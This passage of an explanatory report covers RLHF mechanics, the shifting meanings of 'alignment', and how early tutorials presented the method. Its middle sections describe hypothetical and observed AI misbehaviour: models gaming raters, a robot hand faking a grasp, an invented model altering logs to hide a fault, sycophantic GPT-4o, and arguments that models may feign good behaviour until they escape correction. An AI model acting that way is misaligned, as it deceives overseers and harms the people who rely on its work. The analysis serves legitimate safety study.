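# How RLHF was explained to machine-learning practitioners, and what they came to believe about alignment

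## What RLHF does, and three meanings of "alignment"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

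RLHF came out of AI safety research, and so did the word "align", which developers use to describe what RLHF does to a model. From 2022 on, machine-learning practitioners (people who build, fine-tune or deploy models but don't specialise in AI safety) learned both the method and the word from blog posts, courses, company pages and software libraries. The word has at least three meanings, ranging from "does the task the user asked for" to "won't cause a catastrophe", so practitioners who hear that RLHF aligns models could form very different beliefs about what the training has achieved.

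### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. When it is given a question, it continues the text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the name and Bush's dates in office, then stops.

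Training a model to imitate more human text doesn't fully close this gap. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gave two reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The imitation objective doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a slightly different synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce bad human examples along with good ones.

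The standard recipe has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still imitation. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers continue training the model on those pairs with the same next-token objective as before. The model learns the question-and-answer format. But good demonstrations take skill and time to write, and judging answers is often easier than writing them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this advantage of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* before they turn to its faults.

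In the second stage, a labeller sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A reward model then learns from these choices. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

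To get from numbers to choices, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that difference into a probability. If $s_w$ is the score of the answer that the labeller preferred and $s_l$ the score of the other one, the loss that training tries to reduce is

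$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. Had the labeller picked the other answer, the difference would be −1.5 and the loss about 1.70, and training would change the scores much more strongly. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give a loss of about 0.20, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the loss only through the labeller's choice.

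The reward model reproduces its labellers' judgements imperfectly, and the labellers don't all agree with each other. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward models also tended to favour longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version in 76% of cases, while a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher in only 63%.

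Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm in the early work was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much the model changes in one update. Developers don't use the raw score $r$, though. They subtract a penalty:

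$$r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer has a score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 6, meaning it is about 400 times as likely as it was before. The penalty is 0.6, so the final reward is 1.4. An answer with a lower score of 1.7 but a log-ratio of 1 has a penalty of only 0.1, so its final reward is higher, at 1.6.

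Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the model to keep exploring when it might otherwise collapse into one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable elsewhere. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they tested the effect of weakening the penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

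The penalty is meant to contain the reward model's errors, but it protects much less against errors in the labellers' judgement. If labellers reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score the wrong answer higher, and the language model may not need to move far from its starting point to produce it.

The recipe works very well by the measure it optimises. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Developers have since added a good deal to the recipe, and Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the training that follows next-token prediction. Newer methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) don't use a separate reward model, but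 they still learn from judgements that one answer is better than another.

### Three things "aligned" can mean

In its most modest sense, "aligned" means instruction-following, where the model does the task the user asked for. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), uses the word this way when it says that models that predict the next word "aren't aligned with their users". The stock example at the time was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A model aligned in this sense gives the explanation, whereas GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same kind, as Fortune (2022) reported.

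The word can also mean that the model behaves as a helpful, honest and inoffensive assistant, which this report calls helpfulness tuning. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a standard they adopted from the AI company Anthropic. The two senses often go together, but they conflict when a user asks for the most bigoted text possible. A model that obliges has followed the instruction but failed as an inoffensive assistant. InstructGPT did roughly this when told to be maximally biased, writing more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Someone also has to decide what counts as helpful or harmless. Ouyang and colleagues write that their training fits the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

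Both senses describe outputs, which a person can check by reading when the request is ordinary. The third, intent alignment, concerns motive, which is harder to observe. Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper with colleagues popularised RLHF, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, a human assistant who books the wrong train after misreading an email is still aligned with the employer, but one who books the right train only because the employer is watching is not. Christiano had powerful AI systems in mind, and he admitted that "trying" and "wants" are both hard to define for a machine. A trained system may also aim at something other than the objective its developers trained it on. If his definition is shortened to "does what the user wants", it becomes instruction-following and no longer refers to motive.

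The motive matters most in the third sense, alignment against catastrophic risk: very capable AI does not pursue goals that lead to disaster, even where people cannot check its work. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, ask what would happen if developers used pretraining and RLHF to build artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their argument goes in steps:

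- Human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless while it also gets useful results. A model that understands its own situation can exploit the gap between appearing and being, and misbehave only where it predicts that nobody will notice.
- Training reinforces whatever goals go along with reward, and some of those will be the wrong goals. Many real tasks go better with more resources, for example, so a model may come to pursue resources as a goal in itself.
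- Almost any long-range goal is easier to reach with money and influence, and without being shut down. A model with such a goal therefore has a reason to behave well for as long as its supervisors could still correct it, and to stop when they no longer can.

Such a system could follow instructions politely until it took control of something important. The three researchers call their reasoning "pre-formal" and apply it to systems far beyond those they could test, so it is an argument about where a method leads. Their sense of alignment also covers much of the same good behaviour as the milder senses, since Ngo and colleagues give honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction-following as examples of aligned goals. But they ask whether the system has this behaviour as a goal, and whether that goal holds up in situations unlike its training.

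### When the people rating the work can't check it

A capable model might maintain the control software for a power grid, making the changes engineers ask for. It explains its work clearly, refuses abusive requests and admits small mistakes, so it is "aligned" in the first two senses. During training, though, reviewers had ten minutes for each change, and code that looked right earned the same reward as code that was right. Ngo and colleagues argue that such training can teach a model the goal of being as convincing as possible, because convincing people earns more reward than telling the truth wherever the supervisors are mistaken. Suppose the model then finds a serious fault, which it can either repair or hide by altering the logs. Its long record of good reviews is consistent with either choice. If its goal is approval and altering the logs is easier, it hides the fault and the grid fails.

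The case is invented, and no one has seen a disaster of this sort, but the mechanism does occur on a small scale. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, where it looked as if it was grasping the object.

A better camera would fix that, and Casper and colleagues class missing information as a tractable problem. They call a problem "fundamental" only if no version of RLHF can fully solve it. One such problem is that people judge difficult work badly even when they have all the information. In a 2022 study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Another is that a reward model learns what people approve of, so a model can exploit the difference between work that is good and work that people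 approve of.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that misleads its raters, but the measurement is shaky. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

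Three other researchers then went through the code, and ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the reward model never received the story. The model being trained received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. The researchers fixed this in one of the set-ups and moved to a newer base model, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they restored the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, accuracy fell close to chance, yet the original pattern did not return. They had the computing budget for only that one set-up and did not repeat the part with human judges.

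The critics don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question whether these numbers measure how much standard RLHF leads models to act on it, and they seem to be right. A reward model without access to the story is a decent stand-in for a supervisor who can't check the work, but it poorly reflects how a competent company would train a model to answer questions about a text.

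A commercial product gives better evidence that the incentive is real. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI thinks the click signal was only one of several changes that contributed, and the clicks came from users, whose incentives differ from those of paid labellers. Still, anyone could see this failure by reading the replies, and it got past the company's checks. Users would have no way to notice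 a hidden flaw in a grid's control code until it caused a problem.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, warns that labellers may mark down a correct answer they can't follow, as well as mark up a wrong one that looks convincing. The people who built RLHF for language models knew about this problem early on. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training other AI systems to help.

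One hopeful reply is that good behaviour might carry over to work that nobody checks. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. They took this to suggest that alignment methods could sometimes produce the desired behaviour without direct supervision. Ngo and colleagues cite the same finding as evidence that models can learn broad goals that apply well beyond their training. The finding fits both readings, and whether it is reassuring depends on whether the goal that carries over is doing what people ask or getting their approval. These goals are hard to tell apart on tasks that people can check.

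### Four questions for any explanation of RLHF

A tutorial can teach the whole pipeline correctly without touching any of this, since nobody needs a theory of catastrophe to run the code. An omission alone is therefore weak evidence of confusion. Four questions help to show what a given explanation offered its readers:

1. What problem does RLHF solve? The author may say that it gets a text predictor to answer questions, that it makes the answers pleasant and safe to publish, or that it is a step towards controlling much more capable systems.
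2. What does "aligned" mean? Some authors define the word, and others leave readers to work it out from the examples.
3. Which limits does the author name? Cost and unstable training are engineering troubles. Labellers who can't tell good work from convincing work are a limit on what the method can do at all.
4. Does catastrophic risk appear, and if it does, does the author say whether RLHF addresses it?

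## From safety research to the default product model, 2017 to early 2022

The laboratories that developed RLHF were already using "alignment" to describe a model that follows instructions before anyone wrote a tutorial on the method for practitioners. They came to use the word this way over about five years, starting from a reinforcement learning problem unrelated to chatbots.

### A goal that nobody can write down

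Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers tasks where the rule is harder to write, such as a robot scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. An engineer can write an approximate rule, but a system that gets very good at earning points under it often does things its designers didn't want. The team, split between OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty to wider worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among others. They wrote that being able to communicate our real objectives to a machine would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

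The safety motive takes up only a few sentences. The same introduction also gives a practical motive, which is that people could use reinforcement learning on many more problems if they didn't need a tidy reward function. In 2017, researchers didn't have to choose between the two.

In the experiments, a contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip of each pair. Comparison, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so the contractor kept seeing clips of the agent's latest behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent nearly to the level of one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons, and the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert. To show that the method could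 teach a behaviour with no existing reward function, the researchers trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, landing upright each time. They made the 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also found that when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. Gathering comparisons throughout training guarded against this. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it, such as a backflip, which takes about two seconds to recognise. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can convey a goal with little effort, but they don't test what happens when the person watching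 can't tell whether the goal has been met.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

By December 2021 two of the 2017 authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were at Anthropic, where their new team was working with a much broader system. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) define an AI as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They chose these criteria because the three were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. Helpfulness includes answering concisely and asking for missing details, while harmlessness includes not being offensive and politely refusing to help someone build a bomb.

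The word "laboratory" in the title sums up their argument. Earlier alignment research, they write, had mostly dealt with specialised systems, isolated sub-problems or speculation, because no general and capable AI existed to study. With large language models, researchers could try to align one directly and let anybody probe the result. They share the concern that extremely capable AI will be a qualitatively different problem, but think the best place to start is an aligned baseline at current capability. If that succeeded, researchers would have something to stress-test as models grew. If it kept failing, they would learn where the hard parts were and have a stronger case for caution about scaling models up and deploying them.

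The team did no reinforcement learning in this project. Their main intervention was to place a prompt of about 4,600 words before the user's question, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They tested models on about 200 comparisons they had written themselves, checking which of two answers a model rated as more likely. The prompt helped, especially with larger models. Larger models even improved on the harmlessness questions, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything. The scores should be read with caution, because the models did best on honesty even though they made things up when people talked to them, which the team found "a bit ironic".

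In an appendix, Askell and colleagues define an aligned assistant as one that will always *try* to act in people's best interests and always *try* to avoid deceiving them. This comes close to Christiano's intent alignment, and such an assistant would be aligned in a very strong sense, but the 200 comparisons only test which piece of text a model prefers. Askell and colleagues also considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to correction, but left it out of the slogan. They say that HHH was not designed with security against a partly misaligned AI in mind, and that this would need further work.

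They feared that people might distort words like "helpful" and "harmless" beyond their original meaning, and that progress on alignment could become "an excuse for carelessness" or lead people to conclude that the problem had been dealt with. Some of these worries now look justified, but a reader who remembered only "helpful, honest, and harmless" would not have known about any of them.

### InstructGPT becomes the default

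On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the paid interface through which other companies used its language models. It described the release as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had trained the deployed models with a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe later, so customers weren't using exactly the models in the research paper.

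That paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, followed in March. It calls the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model trained to do the first will therefore disappoint people who want the second. When asked about the moon landing in an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 answered with four more requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

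This resembles the 2017 worry, since in both cases the training objective is a stand-in for what people want. But the 2017 concern was a system that pursues the wrong objective too well. When GPT-3 lists questions for six-year-olds, it is only continuing the text, not pursuing anything at the user's expense. Calling both cases misalignment is defensible, but it made it easy to treat a fix for GPT-3's behavior as progress on the 2017 problem.

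The human side of the project was small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and picked them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content. They worked on three sets of prompts, although the last set needed no human labels at all:

| Stage | Training prompts | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | mostly labellers |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | about 80% customers |
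| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | all customers |

Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money only one person judged most of the comparisons.

The headline result was that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

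The gains in harmlessness were modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. The labelling instructions partly explain this. During training, OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness instead, "since this is what we really care about".

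The researchers first asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped this because it took too much guesswork. Whether a text does harm depends on how someone uses it, which labellers couldn't see. The researchers switched to narrower questions, including whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, labellers were told to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This was a sensible way to rank answers, and it meant that alignment was defined in practice largely as good customer service.

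### Whose preferences, and which future

Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose preferences the model learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's API customers supplied most of the later prompts, and a customer may want something its users don't, such as a model that keeps them on a platform as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they call it impossible to train one system aligned with everyone's preferences at once.

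They work on improving the alignment of existing systems, and they list as a disadvantage that this doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman AI. The advantage is a feedback loop that shows what works. They add that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. One test case was an earlier project on summarising whole books, a task where people struggle to judge the result directly. Elsewhere they warn that alignment techniques are "not a panacea" and that failures could have more severe consequences in the longer term.

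Hardly any of that reached the January announcement. The OpenAI post says that the models are "far from fully aligned or fully safe", but its examples are toxic and biased text, invented facts, and sexual or violent content. It doesn't mention superhuman systems. Someone who read the post but not the 60-odd pages of the paper would have learned that alignment was unfinished, and would have assumed that the remaining work was to fix more problems like these.

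Press coverage moved more plainly from InstructGPT to the control of AGI. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, told Fortune's readers that OpenAI cared about alignment because its mission was to build artificial general intelligence. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, calling alignment "critical to the mission of OpenAI". Jan Leike told Kahn that InstructGPT hadn't completely solved the problem, because "it will still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic". Leike was open about the model's faults, but a reader could easily come away thinking that controlling AGI and getting GPT-3 to answer a question were the same problem, and that OpenAI was partway to solving it.

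### The original alignment tax

RLHF had a cost, and the name for it has since drifted. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax": performance lost in exchange for alignment. (People later used the phrase for the annoyance of a chatbot that refuses too much, which is a different complaint.)

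Their remedy was to keep practising the old skill. They added a second term to the usual reward and penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first average is over the model's answers to customers' prompts. In the second, $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text and $\pi(x)$ is the probability the current model gives it, so the model is also rewarded for continuing to predict ordinary text well. When $\gamma$ is zero, this is plain RLHF. The added term reduced the performance losses on every benchmark and barely changed labellers' preferences. InstructGPT even overtook GPT-3 on one test of commonsense completion, though it still trailed on translation and two reading benchmarks. Increasing the penalty $\beta$ instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored performance on two reading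 benchmarks, perhaps because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts.

Researchers cared about the tax because companies will choose unaligned models if aligned ones are worse at useful work, and they feared the same incentive with much more capable systems. A good alignment technique should therefore be inexpensive and leave the product at least as useful. RLHF did very well by that standard. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 to train GPT-3, and it made the model more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did. Askell and colleagues had found something similar with their prompt, reporting under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" that it made small models worse at coding but improved their two largest.

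A safety technique that pays for itself will spread, which was the hope. But companies then have a reason to adopt it whether or not they care about safety, so its popularity is no longer a sign that they do.

### Did alignment research turn into capabilities research?

Richard Ngo, first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, worked on DeepMind's safety team before joining OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers did so much to make AI more capable that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning". He attributes this to an outlook he calls "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument that a piece of work would help AI go well and almost never called out those who misused such arguments.

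Ngo's history covers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. At OpenAI, RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards scalable oversight, for which Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving each had a proposal. In Ngo's account, the engineering soon lost its connection to those proposals, and little in the papers up to InstructGPT differs from what a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have done. Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment research needed a model strong enough to discuss human values. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Ngo says that Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were inventing the assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one more helpful, honest and harmless.

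The best reply is that alignment ideas needed to be tested on a real model. Ouyang and colleagues note that before InstructGPT, the evidence came from theory, toy environments and public language datasets, the last of which proved misleading. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two popular academic collections of instructions, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five.

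Real use also exposed a small failure of RLHF. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly. This is a harmless example of the gap between what people reward and what they want, and it's hard to see how anyone would have found this example through theory alone.

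Christiano has also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have come later and more abruptly. Ngo quotes this argument and rejects it, saying that doing something earlier usually lets people do more of it later, and that this kind of reasoning can excuse speeding up almost anything.

Ngo seems largely right about effects. The same work did serve both ends, and its authors advertised the fact. He is less convincing about motives, because he relies a good deal on his own recollections and treats convenient arguments as signs of insincerity. He admits he can't tell which of Anthropic's researchers were sincere, and he doesn't claim to be confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. He also wrongly describes the large GPT-3 that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT as already supervised-fine-tuned. It was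 the plain model, so that comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating good answers.

The reply supports the experiments better than it supports the release, because OpenAI collected its customers' prompts from an earlier trial version and had its results before it switched everyone over. The researchers themselves also said that tests on GPT-3 didn't cover the problems that appear only with superhuman systems, where the third sense of alignment matters most.

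In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues anticipated the question of how their project differed from ordinary product work. They granted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but said those companies want a model that does well on their own particular use, whereas InstructGPT was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The distinction lay in the purpose, which an engineer could not learn from the three training stages alone because the procedure was the same either way.

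## The first explanations after ChatGPT, December 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without publishing a paper on it. Engineers who wanted to know how it worked had the InstructGPT paper, plenty of rumour and, from 9 December, a free guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them. Few of these engineers could try the method themselves. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were almost the only organisations using RLHF on large language models, and this was still largely true in spring 2023. Most practitioners therefore learned what RLHF does from other people's descriptions, well before they tried it on a model of their own.

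### The Hugging Face guide

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* begins with the technical problem that nobody can write a loss function for good text. Training requires this function, a number that falls as the model improves. A story should be creative, an informative passage should be truthful, and a piece of code should run. Nathan Lambert and his three co-authors propose using human feedback as the measure instead. They write that RLHF has enabled developers to begin aligning language models with "complex human values".

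That is a larger claim than Ouyang and colleagues had made for InstructGPT, which they said they had fitted to the preferences of their own labellers and researchers. The three examples also differ. A computer can test whether code runs, and the truth of a statement doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, but the quality of a story is a matter of taste. RLHF reduces all three to a single score based on what labellers liked.

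The guide's account of the mechanics is clear and mostly right, which helped it spread. Lambert and his co-authors explain, for instance, that labellers rank answers instead of scoring them because people use a scoring scale in different ways, which makes the scores noisy. They also note that OpenAI paired a language model of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, while DeepMind used 70 billion for both. They suggest that a reward model may need about the same capacity as the model it scores, because it has to understand the text. They don't raise the same concern about the labellers, who also have to understand the text.

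The guide treats gaming of the reward model in much the same way. It explains that without the penalty for drifting away from the original model, training can produce gibberish that "fools the reward model", and it presents this as a training fault with a standard fix. Gibberish is easy to catch because anyone who reads it will reject it, but the guide doesn't discuss wrong answers that would fool the labellers too.

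The guide's section on limits notes that RLHF models still produce harmful or false text without signalling any doubt. Human data is expensive, even though most reward models need only about 50,000 labelled comparisons, and annotators often disagree, with no ground truth to show who is right. Most of the research the section goes on to propose concerns better optimisation algorithms, and it doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

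The guide also makes a small error in saying that the extra term in InstructGPT's training objective drew on the human annotation set. The term drew on GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI had added it to reduce the alignment tax, which the guide never mentions, so readers didn't learn why safety researchers cared so much about keeping an aligned model competitive.

The guide's reading list includes safety literature, such as the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and a study of what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. It is not known how many readers looked up these papers. Teachers did use the guide. For example, Yang credits Lambert and links to the guide in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of Stanford course slides.

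Lambert also presented the material in talks. On 13 December 2022 he gave a live online lecture subtitled "From Zero to chatGPT", which he later described in Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024* (2024) as his first big lecture on RLHF. In a talk on 9 March 2023 about reproducing ChatGPT in the open, he asked how anyone could write a loss function for what is fair, ethical or safe, and advised modelling people's preferences instead. On a slide about what RLHF contributes, he put "Safety / ease of use" on a single line. Slides are abbreviated, but an engineer in the audience had little reason to think that a model could have one without the other.

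### What Lambert had read

Lambert came to RLHF from reinforcement learning and robotics. In early 2023 he set out his views on alignment in his newsletter, in Interconnects' *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*. He opens with a disclaimer: he had done "limited reading" on definitions of alignment for the essay, and there was a large literature on forums that he had tended not to read. (A machine-made summary of his December lecture suggests that he nevertheless recommended two of those forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, to listeners who wanted to learn more.)

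Lambert recalls in the essay that when he was interviewing for jobs in 2022, established researchers from other fields asked him what was going on with "this alignment thing" because he worked in reinforcement learning, and he didn't have a good answer. After ChatGPT, people pointed to him as the right person to do RLHF, again because of his reinforcement learning background.

He knew the argument about catastrophe, though. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and was trying to work out why such books hadn't resonated the way the product race did. He defined alignment as the problem of capturing human values in advanced computer systems, and kept "AI safety" for research motivated by existential risk. He called alignment a real problem, but said he wouldn't really comment on existential risk until people could discuss alignment productively. If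 people couldn't deal with today's problems, he argued, they had no chance with those ten or more years away. His main worry was that a few companies would dominate the market, and he wanted alignment researchers to work with researchers on fairness and bias.

This is a position about priorities, and it's hard to call it a confusion. Under Lambert's definitions, the guide's sentence about human values makes reasonable sense, because RLHF is an early attempt to get values into a model and existential risk is a separate subject. But the guide came out before the essay and doesn't include the definitions. A reader who knew "alignment" from Christiano's writing, or from press coverage about controlling AGI, could take the sentence as a report of progress on those problems.

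### The monster and the mask

A drawing of a Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, helped people remember the stages of training more than any definition did. The monster, which holds up a smiley-face mask, represents the pretrained model. A more human face growing out of it represents supervised fine-tuning, and the mask represents RLHF.

Cho (2023) put the drawing on the first page of *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, class notes for a course at the University of Southern California. He says he relied heavily on several blog posts, including the Hugging Face guide and Chip Huyen's post of 2 May 2023, which he praises for its balance of humour and technical detail. His caption describes the drawing as a series of training steps that make a language model "more aligned with the user's intent".

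The drawing supports two readings. In one, the monster is the mess of the internet, and training makes it presentable to customers. This joke about product polish suits RLHF, which began as a safety idea and found a far larger audience once it made products better. In the other, the mask is the problem, because users see a friendly face and learn nothing about the model behind it. This is roughly the worry that Ngo and colleagues describe about models that behave well because good behaviour earns reward. The drawing fits both the view that RLHF completes the work of alignment and the view that it hides the work that remains, so it doesn't help a newcomer choose between them.

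Cho mostly takes the first reading. He defines alignment broadly in a footnote, as AI systems abiding by the goals, preferences or ethical principles that people intend. But when he explains why a model that already follows instructions needs RLHF, he says that it still has to learn "nuanced concepts like safety, hedging, and friendliness", which treats safety as part of good manners. He also says that, despite trying his best, he couldn't find an account that clearly matched the advantages of RLHF to the faults of supervised fine-tuning. It seemed to him that OpenAI had seen the method work on summaries and wanted to apply it more widely.

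### Why not just imitate good answers?

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, had also puzzled over why anyone would use reinforcement learning when writing good answers and training a model to imitate them is simpler and more stable. In a note from April, Goldberg (2023) considers three reasons, building on a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The first argument, from variety, is that imitation penalises a model for any departure from the demonstrator's wording, even when its own wording is just as good. Goldberg finds this intuitive but unconvincing, because supervised training works well in practice. The second, from negative feedback, is that a model trained only on good examples gets no signal about which of its own guesses are wrong. He thinks this is part of the answer.

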